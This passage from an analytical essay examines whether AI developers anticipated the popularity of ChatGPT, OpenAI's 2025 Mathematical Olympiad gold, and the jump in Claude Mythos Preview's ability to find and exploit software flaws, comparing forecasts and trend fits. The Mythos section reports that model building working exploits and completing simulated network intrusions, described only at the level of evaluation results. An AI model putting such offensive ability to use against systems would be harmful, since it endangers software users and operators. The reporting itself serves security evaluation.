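OpenAI had also given its prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the team. Fedus recalls that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two of them, both founders of companies, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as a sign that people would keep using the product, but at the time it looked like weak interest. The sample was also too small to measure demand precisely. If the testers had been a random sample of the public, five daily users out of 50 would mean that the true share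 of daily users could plausibly have been from 3% to 22%.

Even a perfect measurement of that share would have done little to predict how many people would try ChatGPT. That depended on how fast users told each other about it. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Suppose 10,000 people try a new product on its first day and the total then grows by a constant factor each day. With a factor of 1.5, it has about 51,000 users on the fifth day, near the top of the usual range in the Slack poll. With a factor of 3.2, it has just over a million. Testing the model more thoroughly would not have revealed which factor to expect.

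Familiarity with the model may even have made the forecast worse, because employees who had watched language models improve month by month could not easily imagine meeting one for the first time. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the staff work on these models so much that they "forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes".

Demand was still hard to predict even after OpenAI had more than two years of ChatGPT usage data. When the company added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, the chatbot gained a million users in one hour. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was stunned by what he called "biblical demand".

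### Who was not told

According to the Atlantic account that Willison quotes, many employees who had not worked on the release, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. OpenAI had not ignored safety, as the product team spent much of its final two weeks looking for ways to misuse the system. But such testing can miss rare faults that emerge when many people use a system. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will probably not appear in 50,000 conversations, but will appear about ten times in a million.

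OpenAI's nonprofit board had authority over Altman, who was also a member. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast that the board had received no advance notice of ChatGPT's release: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Transformer published a transcript in *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner repeated the claim in a deposition that a court heard in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, she added that the lack of notice had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication.

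Neither witness is neutral. Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted. Still, two directors gave matching accounts under oath. When Toner first made the claim, Bret Taylor, then chair of OpenAI's board, defended the company in general terms without mentioning ChatGPT. At the trial, Altman answered broader questions about his honesty by saying he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

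Toner saw the lack of notice to the board as part of a pattern of withholding information. A low forecast could also explain it, since executives have little reason to brief directors about a demo they expect to produce one popular tweet, and both explanations may be true. Either way, the launch surprised even the directors, who had no chance to ask beforehand what OpenAI would do if the forecast proved wrong.

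### Google had a similar chatbot and held it back

Google's staff also knew what conversational models could do. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had built one called LaMDA and let several invited authors, including the novelist Robin Sloan, try an experimental writing tool based on it. The public could not use the full system.

Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better, based on an interview with its first product manager, Gaurav Nemade. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before moving to Microsoft, makes a similar claim in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. Both men worked on LaMDA and were speaking after ChatGPT's success, so their ranking of the two systems is weak evidence. There is much less doubt that Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

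Nemade says that Google held LaMDA back for fear of bad publicity. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it, because users had provoked it into posting racist messages. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) reports that Google's own researchers had warned in 2021 that language model development was moving too fast. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up", as quoted by hi, tech.

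Some people at Google seem to have judged demand better than OpenAI's staff did. Suleyman recalls that about half of those involved wanted to launch LaMDA, while the rest worried about safety and harm to Google's search business, ITC.ua reported. A chatbot with 50,000 users would not have threatened Google Search, so anyone who feared for the search business must have thought it possible that very large numbers of people would ask a chatbot instead. However, this is one man's memory, and he gives no figures.

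After ChatGPT's success, Google's management declared a "code red". Shortly before Christmas, the company's top lawyer called in four of his employees on a Friday afternoon, disrupting their weekend, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). In February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told researchers to stop sharing their work freely outside the company, because OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. LaMDA had not suddenly become more capable in those weeks, but Google's managers had learned that the public wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, at least from a small company.

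The public was less forgiving of Google. Tech Brew reported that the company's shares lost $100 billion in value in one day after its chatbot, Bard, made an error in a promotional video. Google's managers had therefore been right about the risk to the company, even if they had underestimated the harm of waiting.

### Was the chat interface itself an advance?

The interface may have mattered more than people imply when they call ChatGPT an old model with a new interface. Thompson (2022) points out in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 took up to two years to gain a million subscribed users, while ChatGPT took five days. Most people can do little with a model that only continues the text they type. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises, which made it a far more capable system for an ordinary user.

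The comparison with GPT-3 can't show how much the tuning contributed, because OpenAI had aimed GPT-3 at developers, who paid to use it in their own programs, whereas ChatGPT was free and needed only a web browser. To isolate the effect of the tuning, OpenAI would have had to offer the public an untuned GPT-3.5 on the same terms as ChatGPT. The newsletter *hi, tech.* asks why, if ChatGPT was merely well executed, only OpenAI had done it. Much of the answer is that Google had built something similar and decided not to release it.

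The objection holds for the public, to whom ChatGPT did bring new abilities. It is much weaker for OpenAI's staff, who had done the tuning themselves, watched testers use the result and still expected a small audience. They knew the chatbot was easier to use than GPT-3 but underestimated how much that would matter to everyone else. The claim that nobody expected ChatGPT is therefore largely false about its abilities but close to true about its popularity, although someone did suggest a million users.

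## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: a result that surprised many of the company's own researchers

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for high-school students. One of the researchers behind it wrote that many of his colleagues had not expected the result. With ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had known what the model could do but misjudged how the public would respond. Two people outside the company had published probabilities for such a gold more than three years earlier, so we can compare what insiders and outsiders expected.

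### Proofs instead of numbers

Contestants at the IMO have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the 19 July announcement by Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project. Wei wrote that the company's model had solved five of the six problems under the same time limits, without tools or internet access, and earned 35 of 42 points. OpenAI had hired three former medallists to grade each proof, and they had to agree on every score. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

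Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five of the six problems and earned the same score, the minimum for a gold medal. The IMO's graders had marked Google's proofs, whereas OpenAI had arranged its own grading.

The result impressed researchers partly because the problems ask for proofs. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which developers had often used as a benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can check that number against the answer key instantly, so a developer can have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and automatically reward each correct answer. But an IMO solution can run to several pages, and one false step can invalidate it. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that a contestant who finds the right final answer but doesn't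 prove it gets at most one point out of seven.

Reinforcement learning on proofs therefore looked impractical. If a training run produced a million proofs and an expert needed an hour to grade each, the grading would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. The mathematician Terence Tao made this objection on a podcast in June 2025, a month before the contest, saying "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

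OpenAI's team said it had found general methods that improved models on tasks whose answers are hard to check, but did not publish the methods. The team also let the model think for hours, compared with seconds for o1, and ran several lines of reasoning in parallel.

### A bet that nobody placed

Noam Brown, who worked on the project with Wei and Sheryl Hsu, wrote on the day of the announcement that people at a leading AI company usually know months before anyone else what the best models can do. He said the techniques this time were so recent that the result "was a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI".

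Brown gave an example in an interview soon afterwards, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. About two months before the contest, he had told another OpenAI researcher he was willing to bet on a gold. The colleague replied that there was "really no chance" and that he would gladly bet against the model at two-to-one odds. That would mean risking $200, say, to win $100, which makes money on average only if the chance of gold is below one in three. The colleague didn't bet, because he thought betting against the team would be bad for morale.

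The odds give only an upper limit on the colleague's probability. Someone who thought gold had a 30% or even a 1% chance would accept them, so his surprisal was at least 1.6 bits and may have been over 6. Brown's willingness to take the other side would be equally weak evidence of his confidence, since at those odds he needed to believe only that the chance was above one in three. Two people who put the chance of gold at 30% and 40% could have made this bet. The words "really no chance" suggest a much wider gap, but Brown is our only source for them, and he was telling the story after his team had won.

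The team also had doubts. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025". Hsu recalled that the mood before the contest "wasn't super optimistic", and that a month or two earlier the model still seemed to need a good deal of improvement. By the time of the contest, Wei thought they had a strong chance of gold but wasn't certain of it. He had been too pessimistic before. In his announcement he wrote that in 2021, as a doctoral student, he had predicted that the best AI would score 30% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, by July 2025, and had thought other people's forecasts too optimistic. By that date, models were scoring close to the maximum.

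As with the low guesses about ChatGPT, hindsight bias can't explain these admissions.

### How three people came to know more than their colleagues

Scientific American describes the project as a "long bet" that the three researchers made a few months before the contest. The ideas started to come together about six months before the interview with Sequoia Capital, and the final push took two months. The team relied on many others at OpenAI, including the people who pretrain the models and those who run them efficiently. But those people could do their jobs without knowing how well the new technique was working.

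Brown recalled that colleagues were sceptical of Wei's idea at first, and that some remained so even after it showed good results. The early evidence was that the model improved on tasks that are hard to check and more often admitted when it had no solution. The team later ran it on an internal set of test problems and gave it much more time to think. Hsu remembers that she began to think gold might be possible after Wei graded the results.

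Very few people could have interpreted that evidence. Brown studied mathematics at university but said he couldn't grade the model's proofs, and Hsu said the same. On the night of the contest, Wei checked the proofs by hand, while Brown could judge the model's progress only from its tone, because it wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used question marks when it wasn't. A colleague from another team who had opened the model's output a month earlier would have found clipped, strange prose and would probably have needed a former medallist to tell whether any of it was correct.

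Even reasonable people who start out agreeing will diverge in these conditions. Suppose two OpenAI researchers both give gold a 20% chance, which is odds of one to four. One of them then sees a test result that is four times as likely if the model is good enough for gold as if it isn't. Her odds rise to one to one, or 50%, while her colleague's remain at 20%. If the model wins gold, her surprisal is 1 bit and his is 2.3 bits. Neither has reasoned badly, but he is more surprised because he didn't see the test result.

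OpenAI's way of choosing projects makes such surprises more likely. Brown said that the company lets researchers pursue ideas that their colleagues doubt. If it backs ten independent projects, each with a 20% chance of success, a sceptic will be right about most of them, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Managers could therefore confidently expect a breakthrough that most of their staff did not, without knowing which project would produce it.

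Google's model also came from a late and disputed decision. In 2024 Google used AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. For 2025, the team replaced it with a general Gemini model, a choice that Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* calls bold and "non-consensus". Yi Tay, one of the project's four co-captains, led the model's training, which took about a week, so most of Google's staff probably had little chance to learn how good it was. Even the team didn't know whether it had won gold until the students' scores were in, because the IMO bases the threshold on contestants' results.

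### What Christiano and Yudkowsky had predicted

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI progress would be gradual or abrupt. They looked for an event to which their views would assign different probabilities and settled on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022).

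Christiano thought the hardest IMO problems would be very difficult for machines, especially one-off puzzles in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He worried mainly that a conventional theorem prover might win gold in an easy year by grinding through the other problems. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers had put too little effort into theorem proving and that finding a missing idea could bring sudden progress. He also thought the future was generally hard to predict, which is a reason to avoid very low probabilities.

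Christiano had at first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his estimate within days after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He explained the initial error shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet, hosted on Manifold. He had been to the IMO himself, and he attributed the error to a habit of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

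A few days before the contest, the market price implied a 45% chance of gold. Comments on the market's page record a price of 82% in early 2025. The later fall probably reflected the approaching deadline and models' poor initial results on the American olympiad in March. The Decoder reports odds below 20% on another market with slightly stricter criteria.

| Forecaster | When | Probability of gold | Surprisal |
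|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Manifold market | early 2025 | 82% | 0.3 bits |
| Brown's colleague | about May 2025 | under 33% | over 1.6 bits |
| Brown | about May 2025 | over 33% | under 1.6 bits |
| Manifold market | July 2025 | 45% | 1.2 bits |

The 2021 forecasts were harder to make than the later ones, because nobody knew then how fast language models would improve or whether a company would try for a gold medal. Brown's colleague only had to forecast two months ahead, and he worked at the company that built the model. Yet in May he gave gold a lower chance than traders who had never seen the model gave it in July.

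Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's by one bit because he had given twice the probability to an AI winning gold by the deadline. But he had still thought it 84% likely that none would, so he did not foresee the result. Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won and that he himself would earn about an eighth of a bit if none did. Christiano would therefore have needed about eight such successes to make up for this one failure.

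Christiano had also written that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt acceleration from 30% to perhaps 50%. The increases would be somewhat smaller if the AI won without solving the hardest problem, as happened in 2025.

Before the contest, he specified what he would accept as a gold. A company could grade its own model if the grading looked defensible, but it could not adjust the system after seeing the problems or make a hundred attempts and report the best. After the contest, Christiano confirmed the result. This settled the market, which required only one of the two men to acknowledge it.

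### How surprising the gold should have been

Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI, which posted its model's proofs online for any competent mathematician to check but published no internal forecast. We don't know how many researchers "many" refers to, or what probability of a gold they would have given in June. Brown's remark was also part of an announcement meant to impress, and a result sounds more impressive if it surprised the company's own experts. His story about the bet and Hsu's and Wei's admissions make it very likely that some people at OpenAI did not expect the gold, but they can't establish that most did not.

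The researchers had some reason to expect the 2025 result. In July 2024, Google's systems solved four of the six problems, which met the silver-medal standard. One more problem would earn gold in most years, and AI companies had strong financial and reputational reasons to try again. Anyone who thought gold very unlikely in the spring of 2025 was giving little weight to Google's result.

The exam also suited the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The IMO normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was among the three hardest since 2000. The other five were all rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before in that period. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30.

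On a normal exam, a model limited to easy and medium problems would have solved four. In the ten years before 2025, four complete solutions were enough for gold only three times, so the same model would more often have won silver. Brown's colleague could have judged the model's ability correctly and still lost his bet because of the problems set that year. Even someone who knew exactly what the model could do could not have been sure of the result, because they would not have known which problems the IMO would set.

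Epoch AI thinks the models' real achievement was reliability. They could submit only one solution to each problem, and since they got nothing for the sixth, they needed full marks on the other five to win gold. As with the ten-step tasks, small differences in reliability compound: if errors are independent, a model that proves each problem correctly 80% of the time has a 33% chance of gold, while one that does so 90% of the time has a 59% chance. Two colleagues who disagreed only slightly about how well the model wrote proofs could therefore have disagreed widely about its chance of gold.

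Some people claimed afterwards that simple extrapolation would have predicted the result. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* bases this claim on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI models can complete. A sceptic replied that software tasks and IMO problems shouldn't be assumed to follow the same timeline. The sceptic also extrapolated from the score of Google's model on the American olympiad in May and estimated that AI needed about another six months, which would have been too late for the contest. Both estimates used a similar trend, so whether it "predicted" gold depended only on the starting point, which a forecast published in advance would have had to choose.

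OpenAI's method was probably more surprising than the medal. After AlphaProof, many people who expected an AI to win gold thought it would be a specialised theorem prover. Fewer expected a general language model to write pages of correct proof in plain English, which depended on a technique that only a few people had seen working.

The three researchers also differed about what would follow. Wei saw an intimidating gap between IMO problems, which take a brilliant student about an hour and a half each, and research that takes perhaps 1,500 hours. Hsu wrote that she would not be surprised if models derived new theorems by the following year. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were resolving open mathematical problems.

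## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a jump in cyber ability

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the general public, mainly because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. The company's security researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to do this, but five of them had suggested in print a month earlier that a similar ability was coming.

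### What Anthropic reported

To attack a program, an attacker must find a flaw in it and then build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was good at finding flaws but poor at building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, describes a version of this test with 250 attempts, so the new model's success rate was probably about 72%.

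Other tests showed smaller gains. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from descriptions, the score rose from 67% to 83%. Anthropic also runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they cause on a five-level scale, with the fifth level being complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten programs.

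The gain was therefore at least seventyfold on Firefox and about a quarter on CyberGym. Part of the difference comes from compounding, as with the ten-step tasks above. If an exploit took ten steps, the success rate on each step would have risen from about 63% to about 97%, still a large improvement.

The Firefox result is also narrow, because nearly all 181 successes relied on the same two flaws and the test left out the browser's outer defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

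Anthropic offered the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the partners would get up to $100 million of free use so that they could repair their software before other developers' models acquired the same skills. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at exploiting flaws had worried them most in internal testing, because the model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. Anthropic said in its first update on the project that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

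### Why "not trained for" does not mean "not expected"

"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues wrote. They attributed the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking. A model that understands how a program works can find its flaws, which is as useful for attacking the program as for repairing it. Autonomy lets the model test an idea, look at the result and try again for hours without help.

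The claim is about what Anthropic put into the training, not what anyone expected to result from it. Either can occur without the other. OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad team worked deliberately on proofs, but many of their colleagues still did not expect a gold medal. Someone at Anthropic could have expected the next model to be good at hacking without wanting that or doing anything to bring it about.

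If the claim is true, the cyber jump should have been easier to foresee, because anyone at Anthropic who expected better code, reasoning and autonomy could have forecast it from those improvements. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it "should be no surprise" that language models are getting much better at writing exploits, and that "the trajectory is clear". But they wrote this after a month of testing, so hindsight bias makes it poor evidence of what they thought in January.

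Outsiders can't check the claim directly, because Anthropic does not publish its training data. The word "explicitly" also limits the claim, since a company could give a model thousands of debugging exercises, many involving security flaws, without ever asking it to attack anything.

There is some indirect support, however, for the idea that such abilities are a by-product of general progress. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute increasingly takes this view. Two companies reaching the same ability within weeks of each other is consistent with it, but this could also happen if both had quietly trained for that ability.

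### What Anthropic's staff had written before April

Anthropic's concern about AI and hacking was public well before Mythos Preview. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, was a witness at a congressional hearing on the future of cybersecurity on 17 December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025). His appearance is good evidence that the company took the subject seriously, but it doesn't show that the company forecast what its next model would do.

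By February the company also had worrying results from testing Opus 4.6. It had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) came closest to predicting the jump in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, published on 6 March. They reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity, but that it was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given the rate of progress, they thought this gap was unlikely to "last very long". A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had largely closed the gap.

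The sentence in the March post may not have been a prediction, because Anthropic had given its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, ten days before the post appeared. All five people who wrote the March post also worked on the April report, which covers about a month of testing. When they wrote the sentence, they may have been about to start that testing, or they may already have seen some results, in which case they were hinting at something they knew.

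Even if they had seen nothing, the sentence gave no date. "Very long" would have been right if the gap had closed in two months, and arguably even in two years.

Anthropic could have recorded a proper forecast without revealing any secrets. In April, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of their reports on flaws that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short string computed from a document that reveals nothing about the text but lets the owner prove later that the document existed when the hash was published. If someone at Anthropic had written down in January what they expected of the new model and published the hash, we would not have to guess what they expected.

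The evidence of foresight is stronger for the model's general ability. According to Anthropic, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Anthropic described this only in April, but holding such a review for the first time suggests that it expected an unusual model. Anthropic reports the leap in cyber ability separately, as something its testers found. As with GPT-3 and GPT-4, the developers seem to have known that the model would be better before they knew which abilities would improve.

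It is harder to judge how well Anthropic had prepared. It already ran its models regularly on a thousand open-source projects, so it could notice a jump in hacking ability. But its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, did not require it to hold the model back, and the safeguards it wanted for a general release did not exist yet. In the six weeks between the first internal use and the announcement, Anthropic decided to restrict the model and recruited dozens of partners.

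OpenAI had also made some preparations. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to offer it to a few companies through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. That programme already existed, so OpenAI had at least considered that it might need one.

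Anthropic took about two months to catch up with the jump in cyber ability. In June, when it released the successors Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it judged that breaking its cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. By October it was offering its most capable models to security professionals through three levels of access.

### How the choice of break point changes the size of the jump

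The system card also reports the jump in general ability. Anthropic measured it with an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they have taken different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

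Anthropic plotted the scores of its best models against time and fitted two straight lines, one for models before a chosen break and one for models after it. Dividing the second slope by the first shows how much progress sped up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post by an independent forecaster in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, gives the slopes for two of the three breaks Anthropic tried.

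| Break placed at | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The models and their scores are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the period over which Anthropic spread the gain. The forecaster read the chart by eye and put Opus 4.6 at about 153 points and Mythos Preview at about 161. At 15.7 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 2.6 points in the 61 days between the two announcements, but it gained about 8, roughly 5.4 more.

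Placing the break at Opus 4.6 puts all of the excess within those 61 days. Eight points in 61 days is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the earlier pace. At the fitted slope of 67.4 points a year, the gain would have been about 11 points. The forecaster acknowledged that he might have misread the chart.

With the break at Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, the second line covers 134 days. It includes about 3 points of ordinary progress up to Opus 4.6 and the 8 points that followed. Eleven points in 134 days is about 30 a year, close to the published 28.8. If Anthropic had placed the break a full year before the announcement, the same excess would have raised the pace to only about 21 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier pace.

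The ratio also depends on the announcement date, which Anthropic chose. If Anthropic had waited another month, the same 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 would have been a rate of 32 points a year, twice the earlier pace. If we instead use the date of first internal use, 24 February, and assume that the early version was already as good, the rate is 154 points a year, almost ten times the earlier pace.

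The model's distance above the old line is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on where anyone puts the break. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so someone extending it would have expected a model this good in September 2026, about five months later than it came.

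These figures are uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to test the model properly. Anthropic warned that its error bars were large and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the jump look bigger or smaller. It also said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

Fitting two lines also assumes that the pace changed. The scores might instead have risen by a single step and then gone back to the old pace. With only one model after the jump, the data fit both descriptions equally well. In the six months after the jump, Anthropic's best model would gain another 34 points at the new pace of 67.4 points a year, but 8 at the old pace.

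### The UK institute's simulated attacks

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so tests by other organisations carry more weight. AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its first results in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

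The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. The average number of steps rose by more than a third, but a reader who saw only the completed attacks would think the model had gained a new ability.

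AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. It finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, though ten attempts are too few to make much of that increase. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ability can evidently jump between two versions of one model, so staff who tried the first version in February and then stopped paying attention could have missed part of the jump.

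The networks in these simulations had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

The institute's past trend estimates are more useful for judging foresight. The institute measures how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length grows 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second, so the revision roughly doubled the length the institute would project a year ahead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both rates.

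The new models beat a curve that AISI had fitted to earlier models, and AISI cautions that such a curve is not a prediction. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* went too far when it concluded from these figures that models were gaining cyber abilities "faster than anyone expected". The figures don't show what people inside Anthropic or OpenAI expected, and the sentence in Anthropic's March post suggests that at least a few of them expected something of the kind.

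AISI also cannot say how far above its curve the new models were, because Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text the model could process. The longest of these tasks takes an expert only 12 hours. The trend before Mythos Preview is fairly firm by comparison. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out.

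The model made less difference to the trend in general software work. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. A single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, but the small change suggests that the jump was sharper in hacking than in programming generally.

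### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Sceptics asked whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, gave different answers for the two skills. For exploiting flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

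The model arrived about seven months ahead of trend, so a forecaster who extended the line would have expected it in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The trend did imply that models would become this good at exploiting flaws fairly soon, but its central estimate was about seven months too late.

The review also explains why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, where a large difference in ability can look small. Newer, harder benchmarks did show a difference between the two models.

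Epoch AI was much less sure that there had been a jump in the ability to find flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the May figure, about 3.6 times the 2025 average, could be due to a better model, more searching, or both, and Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of use at the time.

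The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could compare Mythos Preview with earlier AI tools because they had already run several on their heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. If those tools had left little to find, even a much better model would have looked unimpressive, so the result is better evidence of how good the earlier tools were than of the new model's limits. Epoch AI also cites a startup's claim that small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

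Mozilla rated the model more highly, as equal to elite human researchers, although it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. That can still save a security team a great deal of time.

The clearest jump was therefore in the skill that the March post had singled out. The post was also right about the direction of the change, whether it was a prediction or a hint.

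### Three explanations, and what later models suggest

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* was written by someone who had published an article on the future pace of AI shortly before the announcement. He admitted afterwards that he had "completely failed to anticipate this", meaning the jump in general ability rather than in hacking. He had no access to Anthropic's models. The cause of the jump determines what he should have expected and what Anthropic's staff could have known.

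One possibility is that progress really did speed up. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers, who told the company they had made them without much help from AI. It has given some outside reviewers more detail, but concedes that this is the part of its case it is least able to support in public. If it is right, the researchers who made the advances had good reason to expect a jump, as the three people on OpenAI's olympiad team did, while colleagues elsewhere in the company may have had none. The forecaster did not think progress was likely to stay three times as fast, but he calculated that if it did, models would by the end of 2026 be completing software tasks that take a person about five years.

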